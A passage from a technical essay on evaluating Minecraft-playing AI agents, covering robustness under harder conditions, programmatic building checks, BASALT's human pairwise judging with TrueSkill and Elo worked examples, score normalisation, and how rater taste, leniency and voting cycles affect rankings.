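The spread also combines the agent's consistency with differences between the tasks. If a sandstone palace is harder to build than a small hut, a perfectly reliable agent may still get uneven scores. Repeating each task several times would separate these effects. The lowest score, which is 4 for A and 6 for B in the example, would also be more informative for anyone worried about bad results.

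### Robustness under harder conditions

Zheng and colleagues test something closer to the usual meaning of robustness by keeping the goal the same and making the surroundings harder. In the simple mode of the "sleep in bed" task, the bed is directly in front of the agent on an empty plain, and the agent only has to right-click it. In hard mode, both are inside a house with other objects. There, GROOT, the agent that learns from gameplay videos, sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the house instead, and its average task progress fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

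They ran GROOT on six tasks, with ten seeds per mode:

| Task | Simple | Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| Fight skeletons | 0.56 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Build a Nether portal | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Craft a cake | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

The bed and skeleton tasks account for about three quarters of the overall drop. Zheng and colleagues list fighting skeletons among the tasks where performance stayed relatively stable, although it had the second-largest drop. With ten seeds per mode, the small changes on the pumpkin, cake and iron ore tasks could easily be noise.

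This test is much better evidence of robustness than an even set of scores, because it shows whether a skill still works when the setting changes. But the size of the drop can also mislead, since a weak agent's score has less room to fall. On a larger set of 100 tasks, STEVE-1's task progress fell from 31.4% in simple mode to 23.1% in hard mode, while the diamond-trained version of VPT fell from 25.9% to 21.0%. STEVE-1 dropped more but still did better in hard mode. Researchers should report both scores and the difference.

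"Hard" also covers several kinds of change, including bad weather, distracting objects and more cluttered surroundings. A drop in performance shows that an agent had trouble with the particular changes the designers made, but the agent may cope well with others.

### A client's wishes as building requirements

Another way to limit the effect of taste is to turn what someone wants into requirements before anyone builds. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, August 2026) does this for 723 construction instructions based on task designs by a civil engineering academic. The instructions leave much of the design open, so many buildings can pass, and programs do all the scoring.

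One client wants a wheelchair-accessible house for an elderly person. The instruction defines this as a single level with one room, one bed, no stairs and doorways at least two blocks wide. To check access, a program first confirms that the floor is no higher than the ground outside. It then searches outward from a starting point, moving only across floor at the same height with enough headroom. The house passes this check if the search reaches the outside. The search doesn't test whether a wheelchair has room to turn.

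In another task, the client asks for a three-room house, then changes the request to four rooms. A program takes a horizontal slice through the building at walking height, marks all the air connected to the outside, and counts the enclosed spaces that remain. This method counts a sealed cupboard as a room and leaves out any room with an open doorway to the outside.

Lee and colleagues group the scores under three headings:

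- **Accuracy** covers materials, shape and size.
- **Safety** includes a pass-or-fail check that every block connects to the ground. Some tasks also have a stability score, min(1, *σ*ref/*σ*max), where *σ*max is the highest stress in the agent's structure and *σ*ref is the highest stress in a good human design. In one example, a roof on badly spaced columns had a peak stress of about 140 megapascals, compared with 60 for a balanced layout. Its score would be 60/140, or about 0.43.
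- **Planning** covers building in a possible order, such as columns before the roof, and avoiding unnecessary movement. For *n* blocks, the movement score is (*n* − 1)/*L*, where *L* is the total distance between successive blocks, counted along the grid. Laying a 10-by-10 floor in a zigzag scores 1. Starting every row from the same side makes *L* = 180, so the score is 99/180 = 0.55.

An instruction counts as solved only if the building passes every applicable pass-or-fail check. GPT-5 mini, the best of the four models in the main test, solved 39.6% of the instructions. Two professional construction engineers solved about 90% of a 25-task subset. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

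Lee and colleagues say that failing a check reveals a clear violation, but passing them all doesn't guarantee a good building. For example, one of their tasks is to build the largest possible single-room cabin from 56 planks. The intended answer is a hollow cube four blocks wide, which uses 4³ − 2³ = 56 planks. Models often found this solution, and the human participants never did. But the cube has no doorway, and a client who asked for a cabin would probably want one.

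## Collecting pairwise human judgements and turning them into ratings

Besides writing well-defined questions, researchers running a human evaluation have to decide which performances each rater sees, remove careless answers, and turn thousands of verdicts such as "the left player was better" into one score per agent. BASALT's organisers published each step of their procedure and the 2022 judgements, and their figures show that some of these choices changed the ranking.

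### From a seed to a verdict

The organisers kept back a set of test seeds for each task (Milani and colleagues list eleven), ran every agent on them and saved a video of each episode. Two human experts from the organising team played the same tasks to provide an upper bound, and an agent that acted at random provided a lower bound.

In 2022, each time a rater opened the judging page, the server did the following:

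1. It chose one of the four tasks at random.
2. It chose two agents, aiming for the pair whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings.
3. It showed a video of each agent, side by side, from the same seed.

The shared seed removes one source of luck, the agents' starting positions. If one agent started beside a cave and the other a long walk from one, a comparison would mostly measure that difference.

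The page also showed the task description and examples of good performances. On the waterfall task, the rater first answered factual questions about each player, such as whether it had created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the waterfall in view. The rater then said which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. Finally, the rater gave the overall verdict (left, right or draw) and the written justification. Only the overall verdict counted towards the ratings, though the other questions could help raters reach it.

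One rater on the waterfall task wrote that they chose the right-hand player because the left-hand one couldn't climb a mountainside. The right-hand player hadn't finished the task either, but it seemed able to move around. In the ratings, this win counts as much as one for a beautiful waterfall over a dull one.

### Screening the raters

The 2021 contest relied on a small pool of hired contractors. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for providing the comparisons. In 2022, the organisers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, and screened them in three ways:

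- **Work record.** Raters needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs on the site, and an acceptance rate of 99% or more.
- **Knowledge of the game.** They took a short multiple-choice quiz on basics such as what a bed does and which creatures can hurt a player. To pass, they had to get at least 65% of the checkboxes right.
- **Quality of the answers.** The organisers read the justifications and removed answers with duplicated or irrelevant text.

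The last check removed 417 answers (12% of the total) and left 3,049 from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues say these written reasons helped substantially in finding bad answers, and they recommend the same set-up for future contests. A check on the text doesn't depend on which agent the rater preferred, so it is unlikely to favour a particular team. However, it would miss a rater who barely watched the videos but wrote a plausible reason, and it is probably less effective now that a language model can write the reason.

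The most active worker gave about 10% of the answers, which Milani and colleagues consider a healthy spread. However, around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, together at least a third of the total. If their tastes differed from everyone else's, those differences could affect the results quite a lot.

### How TrueSkill represents skill

The simplest score, the share of comparisons that an agent won, depends on which opponents it faced, so an agent that the server often paired with the human experts would look worse than it was. A rating system corrects for the strength of the opponents.

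BASALT used TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, designed for matching players in Microsoft's online games. Researchers still use it to rank AI systems; *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), for example, applies it to language models. TrueSkill has three main parts:

- **A belief about skill.** Each agent's skill *s* is unknown. TrueSkill represents it by a normal distribution with mean *μ*, the best estimate, and standard deviation *σ*, the uncertainty.
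- **Performance noise.** In any one match, an agent's performance is *p* = *s* + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *β*. A weaker agent can therefore win sometimes.
- **A draw margin.** Agent 1 wins if *p*₁ exceeds *p*₂ by more than a margin *ε*. If the two performances are within *ε* of each other, the match is a draw.

TrueSkill has no term for the rater, so in BASALT its noise term has to cover both the luck of an episode and the choice of rater. It treats a disagreement caused by taste like any other random variation.

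People find it hard to choose *ε* directly, so they usually set it from how often they expect a draw. For two equally skilled agents,

P(draw) = 2Φ(*ε* / (√2 *β*)) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2. The update starts with two quantities:

*c* = √(2*β*² + *σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) and *t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂ − *ε*) / *c*.

Here *c* is the standard deviation of the predicted difference in performance, and *t* measures how strongly the ratings favoured the actual winner. Two correction factors follow, with φ standing for the height of the standard normal curve:

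*v* = φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*) and *w* = *v*(*v* + *t*).

The new ratings are then

- *μ*₁ + (*σ*₁²/*c*)*v* for the winner's mean,
- *μ*₂ − (*σ*₂²/*c*)*v* for the loser's mean, and
- *σ*²(1 − (*σ*²/*c*²)*w*) for each agent's variance, using its own *σ*.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same update for the winner but omits the draw margin, which is equivalent to setting *ε* = 0.

If the winner was the clear favourite, *t* is large, *v* is close to zero and the ratings barely change. An upset makes *v* large, so the ratings change more. The factor *σ*²/*c* makes uncertain ratings change more than settled ones.

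### One win, worked through

With the usual settings, a new agent has *μ* = 25 and *σ* = 25/3, or about 8.33. The noise *β* is half of that, about 4.17. A draw probability of 10% gives *ε* ≈ 0.74. When one new agent beats another:

- *c* = √(2 × 17.36 + 69.44 + 69.44) ≈ 13.18
- *t* = (25 − 25 − 0.74) / 13.18 ≈ −0.056
- *v* ≈ 0.834 and *w* ≈ 0.649
- Each mean moves by (69.44 / 13.18) × 0.834 ≈ 4.4.
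- Each new *σ* is √(69.44 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.649)) ≈ 7.17.

The winner's rating rises to about 29.4 and the loser's falls to about 20.6. The documentation for a Python version of TrueSkill gives the same result to three decimal places.

If the two new agents draw instead, both means stay at 25 but each *σ* falls to about 6.46, lower than after a win. When draws are rare, a draw is good evidence that two agents are close in skill.

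The assumed draw rate also changes how much a win raises an agent's rating. At 80%, the actual rate in BASALT's first year, the same win would raise the winner's rating to about 31.3 instead of 29.4, because an agent has to be clearly better to win when most comparisons end in a draw.

Microsoft displayed *μ* − 3*σ* on Xbox, a cautious estimate that starts at 0 and keeps players with few games off the top of the leaderboard. BASALT used *μ* alone in its final scores, so two agents with the same mean got the same score even if one rating was much less certain.

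### Comparison with Elo

The best-known alternative is Elo, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959. Each player has a single rating *R*, and player A's expected score against player B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*A − *R*B)/400)).

A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. After the game, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a fixed number that limits how far one game can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) uses this formula and these scores for language-model agents that play games.

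According to Microsoft, the main difference is that TrueSkill describes each player by two numbers, an average and an uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that a new agent A has just beaten another new agent B, and a third new agent C then beats A.

| | Elo, starting at 1500 with *K* = 24 | TrueSkill, starting at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A after beating B | 1512 | 29.4 |
| A after losing to C | 1499.6 | 25.0 |
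| C after beating A | 1512.4 | 31.0 |

In Elo, C gains the 12.4 points that A loses, but in TrueSkill C gains 6.0 and A loses only 4.4, because A's rating was a little more certain.

Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo partly for its uncertainty estimates, which help organisers decide when they have enough comparisons and which pair to show next. They also mention that TrueSkill can handle matches between more than two agents, but this didn't matter for BASALT because its raters compared only two at a time.

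For two-player matches, TrueSkill's predictions are only slightly better than Elo's overall. Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on results from a trial version of the shooting game Halo 2. In one-against-one games, Elo's predictions were wrong 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill's 32.4%. The gap was much larger when each system was tested on the games that were most evenly matched according to the other's ratings. Elo's predictions were wrong in 40.6% of those games and TrueSkill's in 30.8%.

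Both systems usually update after every match, so the order of the matches affects the ratings. If C beats A before A beats B, C finishes on 29.4 in TrueSkill instead of 31.0, because C's rating doesn't rise when A later turns out to be stronger. This is reasonable for people, who improve over time, but order shouldn't matter for a recorded agent, which doesn't change. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* avoids the problem in its skill profiles by fitting the ratings to all the results of a game at once. In BASALT, the effect was probably small by the end, since 3,049 comparisons among 17 agents come to about 90 per agent on each task.

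### Combining the four tasks

An agent can be good at finding caves and hopeless at building, so BASALT gave each agent a separate rating on each task. To combine them, the organisers converted each rating *x* to

(*x* − *μ*) / max(*σ*, 1)

and averaged the results over the tasks. In this formula, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' ratings on that task, not the belief about a single agent.

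Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, originally planned to divide by *σ* itself, without the floor of 1, so that no task would count for more than the others. But if all the agents do about equally well on a task, *σ* is tiny, and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into large ones. With the floor, a task on which no agent stands out has little influence on the result.

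In 2021 this decided who won. The published house-building scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.09, which means that the floor applied. TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single submission was typically around 0.7, so the order of the house builders was almost pure noise. Recalculating the averages from the published scores without the floor gives a different winner:

| Team | House score | Average with the floor | Average without it |
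|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.06 | 0.67 (1st) | about 0.5 (4th) |
| obsidian | 0.15 | 0.61 (2nd) | about 1.3 (1st) |
| NotYourRL | 0.03 | 0.55 (3rd) | about 0.8 (2nd) |
| mina | 0.18 | 0.05 (4th) | about 0.7 (3rd) |

The floor is the better rule because without it, mina's lead of 0.24 over KAIROS on house building, which is well within the noise, would have grown to more than two and a half standard deviations.

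The floor also has the drawback that tasks which clearly separate the agents carry more weight in the average, even if nobody thinks they are more important. KAIROS, for example, owed its first place to a single result, 2.81 on the waterfall task, where the ratings were widely spread.

### The 2022 results

These are the normalised scores from the 2022 contest for the top three teams and the four reference players:

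| Task | Human expert 2 | Human expert 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Cloning baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

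The cloning baseline was the organisers' own agent, trained to imitate human players. The retrospective's text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but GoUp's four scores add up to 2.91, so 2.09 is probably a mistake.

The ranking passes a basic sanity check because both experts are well ahead of every program and the random agent is last on every task. GoUp won by combining image recognition with hand-written scripts, including a fixed routine for building pillars, walls and doors. Its lead comes almost entirely from the waterfall and house tasks, where a script can complete most of the task once the agent has found a suitable place.

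### Draws

In 2021, 80% of the comparisons ended in a draw, so a thousand comparisons produced only about 200 winners. The rate was much lower in 2022:

| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 201 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 404 | 44% |
| House | 731 | 320 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues collected more answers for the pen and house tasks because so many of them were draws.

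The fall from 80% has three possible explanations, and the published figures don't separate their effects. The 2022 agents were better. The organisers also moved from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers, which they acknowledge may explain the difference. Finally, the range of players changed. The 2022 comparisons included two experts, who were much better than the programs, and a random agent, which was much worse, and pairs this uneven are easy to judge.

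How the server picks pairs can also affect the draw rate. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the most informative match is the one whose result is hardest to predict. Choosing such matches favours pairs of similar agents, which are also the most likely to draw, so a high draw rate may partly mean that the server is choosing its pairs well.

A draw is also ambiguous, because it can mean "both good" or "both useless". The waterfall form told raters to answer "draw" on the choice of location if neither player had made a waterfall. Two agents that achieve nothing therefore get the same result as two that build equally good waterfalls. The factual questions on the form help to separate these cases, because they record whether each player built anything.

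### Would the same team win again?

The top three teams of 2021 finished within 0.12 of each other. Shah and colleagues write that a rerun could plausibly have ranked them differently, even after thousands of comparisons. A rough calculation supports this. If the uncertainty is 0.7 on each task and the errors are independent, a team's average over four tasks has an uncertainty of up to 0.35, about three times the gap between first and third. The three teams' lead of at least 0.50 over fourth place is more convincing.

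In their proposal, Shah and colleagues acknowledged that different judges could not give exactly the same scores again, but expected the scores to be similar and consistent. The results support that expectation for the gap between the top three and everyone else, but not for the order of the three prizes.

A ranking based on few comparisons can be much worse. Paid judging was too expensive to run throughout the 2021 contest, so the organisers also set up a public leaderboard where anyone could compare agents. Entrants had to judge other teams' agents whenever they submitted a new version. The final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. Shah and colleagues blame a lack of comparisons, though the raters were different too. They recommend that future organisers either make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

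This did practical harm because the leaderboard was the main feedback teams had while developing their agents. It could have done more harm if paid judging of every entry had proved too expensive, because the plan in that case was to judge only the entries that ranked highest on the public leaderboard.

### Ratings have no meaning outside the group

A rating describes only an agent's position among the agents in the comparison. The KAIROS team averaged 0.67 in 2021 and −0.36 in 2022, but its second agent wasn't necessarily worse, because the 2022 group contained different agents. That group also included the human experts, who raised the mean and so lowered everyone else's normalised score. Eight of the eleven teams listed that year have a negative average.

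One partial remedy is to fix one member of the group as a reference point. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models at negotiation, sets Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating to 0 and rates the other models relative to it. Organisers could align their scales across years by keeping the same reference agent, as long as the tasks and the raters stayed similar.

Milani and colleagues released the 2022 BASALT videos, the judgements and the code for the judging page, so a team with a new agent can record it on the same seeds and pay only for comparisons that involve it. Their rules require that the agent see only the screen image and that people make the final judgement.

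### Later agents on the same tasks

In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Mirror on the eleven BASALT seeds. One part of Mirror generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next, and another learns by trial and error which key presses and mouse movements would make it happen. The team used what they call objective criteria instead of asking people to compare videos. An agent passes the cave task if it enters a cave or ravine, and the waterfall task if it places the water and has the waterfall in view in the last frame.

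| Task | Mirror, self-taught | Mirror, trained on recorded actions | UniTeam | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

STEVE-1, GROOT and two newer agents each found a cave in 36% to 45% of episodes and failed every episode of the other three tasks.

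Finding a cave is now close to solved, but the building tasks are not, at least for agents that learn their behaviour instead of following a script. With eleven seeds, each episode accounts for about nine percentage points, so the two versions of Mirror differ by only one episode on each of the first two tasks.

Success rates are easier to compare across papers than TrueSkill ratings, but they leave out much of what made these tasks open-ended. The task description that Ryu and colleagues quote asks for a beautiful waterfall and a nice view of it, but their score doesn't measure how beautiful the waterfall is or how good the view is. Self-taught Mirror and GoUp tie at 36%, but that doesn't show whose waterfalls look better. On the house task, GoUp's 91% is close to the human 100%, yet the 2022 raters gave its houses 1.11 and the experts' houses about 2.3.

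## Measuring and limiting the effect of raters' preferences

GoUp's rating for its houses combines verdicts from many people, and some of them probably like plain, sturdy buildings more than others do. TrueSkill treats such differences as random. To find out how much taste matters, researchers have to separate it from carelessness and leniency, which can look like taste in a single set of scores. Careless errors, such as clicking the wrong button, might not happen again if the rater watched the same video next week. Leniency raises all of a rater's marks.

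### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians separate these by writing the mark *x* that rater *j* gives to agent *i* as a sum:

*x* = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ + *t*ᵢⱼ + *e*

Here *m* is the overall mean, *a*ᵢ is the agent effect (how far the agent's average is above or below *m*), and *r*ⱼ is the rater effect, which captures leniency. The agent-by-rater interaction, *t*ᵢⱼ, reflects the rater's taste. It measures how much more this rater likes this agent than the first three terms predict. The error *e* changes each time the rater judges.

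Suppose one agent builds a tower and another builds a cottage. Two raters, Ana and Ben, score both buildings out of ten, then score them again a month later.

| | Tower | Cottage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, then 10 | 5, then 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 4, then 5 | 6, then 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. The tower averages 7, so its agent effect is +1. Ana's marks also average 7, so her rater effect is +1. If only these effects mattered, she would give the tower 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. Her two marks for the tower average 9.5, so the effect of her taste for it is +1.5. The same calculation gives −1.5 for Ana and the cottage, −1.5 for Ben and the tower, and +1.5 for Ben and the cottage.

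The researchers can estimate the size of the error from the repeated marks. Each pair differs by 1, which gives an error variance of 1²/2 = 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7. If Ana had marked the tower only once, the researchers could not have told whether the gap between her mark and 8 came from taste or error.

Ana might remember her first mark and repeat it, which would make her look more careful than she is. Each agent also needs several episodes, or the luck of one episode becomes part of its agent effect. Even then, the interaction can reflect a consistent misunderstanding of the task as well as taste. If every rater overlooks the same missing door, the mistake raises the agent effect, and repetition won't reveal it.

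### Correlation and kappa

Most studies report how closely several people's judgements of the same episode match, but don't ask those people to repeat their ratings.

For marks, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two raters' marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores leniency, since a rater who always gives two points less than another still correlates perfectly with them. If *A*, *T* and *E* are the variances of the agent effect, taste and error, and all raters spread their marks about equally, the expected correlation between two raters is

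*A* / (*A* + *T* + *E*).

A low correlation can therefore mean that tastes differ, that raters are careless, or just that the agents are all about equally good.

For categories such as "left", "right" and "draw", researchers often use kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters a lot when draws are common. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of comparisons. At the 80% draw rate of BASALT's first year, with the other answers split evenly between left and right, they would agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time by chance. Kappa would be only 0.04/0.34, or about 0.12. At the 31% draw rate of the 2022 waterfall task, chance agreement falls to about 33% and the same 70% gives a kappa of 0.55.

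The BASALT organisers did not publish a figure for agreement between raters in either contest, but *MCU* gives one. Zheng and colleagues had 20 expert Minecraft players each spend an hour judging recordings of agents and people. Different players' marks for the same recording correlated at 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity.

By the formula above, real differences between recordings account for about 83% of the variance in the progress marks and 69% in the creativity marks. The rest comes from raters' taste and carelessness, and perhaps also from differences in their leniency if the calculation pooled many different pairs of raters.

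The lower figure for creativity could mean that creativity is more a matter of taste, but it could also arise because the agents in *MCU* showed very little creativity. When recordings hardly differ, the same amount of carelessness by raters lowers the correlation more. The comparison also depends on the sample size. With 50 recordings, for example, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 0.72 to 0.90 for progress and from 0.51 to 0.81 for creativity.

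A correlation of 0.69 between individuals is also less worrying when researchers average over several people. If individuals correlate at *ρ*, the averages of two separate panels of *n* people should correlate at *nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For creativity, this gives 0.92 with five people per panel and 0.99 with 49, the number who filled in questionnaires for *Creative Agents*. If Zhang and colleagues' raters were about as consistent as these players, a second panel of similar people would have given nearly the same averages.

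### What GDMC judges wrote about

Agreement figures don't show what people disagree about. Judges in GDMC, the settlement-building contest, can explain their scores in written comments. In *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023) analysed the comments from 2018 to 2020, by 17 judges on 21 entries. They labelled the subjects raised in the first year, extended the labels over the next two years, and grouped them into 15 themes.

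They were partly following up a remark by a judge in 2021, who had scored every entry by the official guide and found that the highest-scoring entry wasn't their favourite.

The judges' comments all concerned whether the settlement was believable. A floating house or a straw hut hundreds of metres wide made it less so, and a single odd detail could turn a judge against a whole settlement. Judges also liked variety, which isn't one of the contest's four criteria, although the guidance on aesthetics mentions variation between buildings. But they also wanted the buildings to look as if they belonged together, and Hervé and colleagues could not determine the right balance.

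What judges found believable depended on what they expected, and they expected different things:

- Some praised an entry as great work for an algorithm, while others compared it harshly with what people build. The official scale is supposed to settle this, since it ties the marks to human builders.
- Some saw a departure from real towns as a flaw, and others saw the same feature as a clever use of the game's own logic.
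- Using local materials for the buildings seemed innovative in the first year and boring by the fourth.
- Some wrote far more than others about things that matter in play, such as keeping monsters out. Hervé and colleagues suspect that the judges differed in how well they knew Minecraft, and some entrants have complained that certain judges evidently don't play it.

Taste explains only part of the variation in scores. If a judge marks every entry generously because an algorithm made it, the rater effect captures that leniency. When judges grow bored with the use of local materials, the standard changes for everyone, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

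Differences in experience are harder to handle. In Minecraft, monsters appear in the dark, so an experienced player will mark down a village without lights. A judge who doesn't know this will consistently rate unlit villages too highly. The formula can't distinguish this error from a taste for unlit villages, but the judge would probably change their mind if somebody explained the rule. A knowledge test like the one BASALT used can reduce this kind of disagreement without affecting real differences in taste.

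The comments were optional, and Hervé and colleagues did not estimate how much each theme affected the scores. A judge may write three sentences about a windmill but base the score mainly on the roads.

### Professional designers judging AI work

The clearest attempt to separate shared standards from taste comes from outside games. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 professionals from Contra, a network of independent creative workers. About five of them judged each kind of AI-made work: landing pages (the first page a visitor sees on a website), desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos.

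The study followed a typical project through three stages: early ideas, a mockup and final refinements. For each of 93 prompts, four AI models produced one result each. The evaluators saw all six possible pairs without the models' names and picked the one they preferred each time. They then rated every result from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- Prompt adherence: did it do what the prompt asked?
- Usability: would it work in a real campaign or product?
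- Visual appeal: is it interesting, cohesive and polished?

Hopkins and colleagues expected evaluators to agree most on prompt adherence and least on visual appeal. Agreement was consistently higher on adherence. One advertising image received visual appeal scores from 1 to 4. One evaluator found it "editorial and stylish", like luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap.

The evaluators' agreement also varied by stage. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the evaluators rank the results identically and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement.

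| | Early ideas | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

For advertising images, evaluators paid more attention over time to things that people can check, such as typography, which they mentioned in 3% of comments at the first stage and about 34% at the last. For landing pages, one result often stood out early. By the last stage, all four models made decent pages, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4, and evaluators increasingly said they were choosing by personal preference.

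Agreement was low overall. Hopkins and colleagues also computed Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters and numerical scores. They published 60 values, one for each model at each stage of each kind of work. Of these, 52 are below 0.4, and only one is above 0.67, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The values may be low partly because each covers a single model's results, which may not differ much in quality.

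Hopkins and colleagues conclude that disagreement between professionals reflects real differences in taste, not measurement error. I would be more cautious here — 

the design includes no repeated ratings, so it can't rule out carelessness. The landing-page figures are also what the correlation formula predicts when results become more alike. At the refinement stage, a statistical test found no clear difference between the four models' ratings (*p* = 0.47). When four pages are about equally good, small slips are enough to scramble the rankings, even if everyone has the same taste.

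The written comments are better evidence that taste influenced the judgements, because several evaluators said explicitly that they relied on it. The main result also matches *MCU*, where people agreed more about progress than about creativity. But with only about five evaluators per kind of work, one unusual evaluator could change the figures considerably.

### What standardising and voting can fix

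The standardising that Zhang and colleagues applied to each person's marks deals well with leniency. In this example, four raters mark a tower, a hall and a cottage:

| Rater | Tower | Hall | Cottage | Standardised marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 6 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Cleo | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 6 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Dan | 3 | 6 | 9 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Ana is much more generous than Cleo, but their standardised marks are identical. Ana and Ben still have opposite preferences, so the winner depends on who is on the panel. With Ana, Cleo and Ben, the tower beats the cottage by 0.41 to −0.41. If Dan replaces Cleo, the cottage wins by the same margin. With all four raters, the three buildings tie at 0.

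Standardising also removes differences in how strongly people feel. Ben barely cares which building wins and Dan cares a lot, but their standardised marks are the same. This is reasonable if Dan just uses more of the scale than Ben, but misleading if Dan really dislikes the tower.

Pairwise comparisons remove leniency without any standardising. When rater *j* compares agents 1 and 2, the difference between the two marks they would give is

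(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*t*₁ⱼ − *t*₂ⱼ) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The rater effect cancels out, but taste and error remain.

A majority vote, which Zhang and colleagues used for their pairwise comparisons, works well if a large majority of people agree. If 70% of the population prefers one of two buildings, a random panel of three picks it 78% of the time and a panel of 49 almost always does. If only 55% prefer it, the panel of three picks it 57% of the time and the panel of 49 about 76%, so roughly one in four of the larger panels would pick the less popular building. Zhang and colleagues could have shown which of their results were this close by publishing the vote counts.

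Their questionnaires might also be usable for measuring raters' taste. If each person judged all four agents on all 20 instructions, the instructions could serve as repeated ratings. Someone who favoured the same agent across instructions more consistently than the other 48 people did would show a stable preference for its style.

Collecting more ratings helps with taste only if they come from more people. If *n* raters each judge an agent *k* times, taste and error together give its average mark a variance of

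*T*/*n* + *E*/(*nk*).

Suppose *T* and *E* are both 1. The mean of a hundred ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.46 if five people supplied them, and 0.14 if a hundred people did. The 3,049 BASALT comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than the same number spread evenly across many workers, since around ten workers supplied at least a third of them.

Who the raters are also matters. A large panel of architects will still favour what architects like. Milani and colleagues collected no demographic information about BASALT's raters. This protects the raters' anonymity, but the researchers acknowledge that it also prevents anyone from checking whether age, country or other characteristics affected the verdicts.

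### When the majority goes round in a circle

Voting has a stranger problem, known as the Condorcet paradox after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Suppose three new raters rank the same buildings:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Tower | Hall | Cottage |
| Finn | Hall | Cottage | Tower |
| Gus | Cottage | Tower | Hall |

Eva and Gus prefer the tower to the hall, so the tower wins 2–1. Eva and Finn prefer the hall to the cottage, so the hall wins 2–1. But Finn and Gus prefer the cottage to the tower, so the cottage wins 2–1. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

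No single scale can represent this, because the tower would need a higher number than the hall, the hall a higher number than the cottage, and the cottage a higher number than the tower. A system such as Elo or TrueSkill, fitted to all the votes together, would give the three buildings equal ratings. It would also give equal ratings to three identical buildings, although none of these raters thinks that any two of the tower, hall and cottage are equally good.

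If three raters ranked three buildings at random, they would produce a cycle one time in 18. Real tastes are less random. Cycles also can't happen with an odd number of raters if their tastes differ along only one dimension, for example if each rater has an ideal height and likes a building less the further it is from that height. They become possible when raters care about several things at once, such as height, materials and fit with the village.

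In one small check from the Human Creativity Benchmark, the votes fit a single ranking. For product videos at the early-ideas stage, Google's Veo 3.1 beat all three rivals with between 58% and 64% of the votes, Kling 3.0 beat the other two, and those two tied.

The BASALT data include too few comparisons for the same test. Seventeen agents make 136 possible pairs, so 3,049 comparisons over four tasks average between five and six per pair on each task. With so few votes, some cycles would appear by chance.

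### Does it help to seem human?

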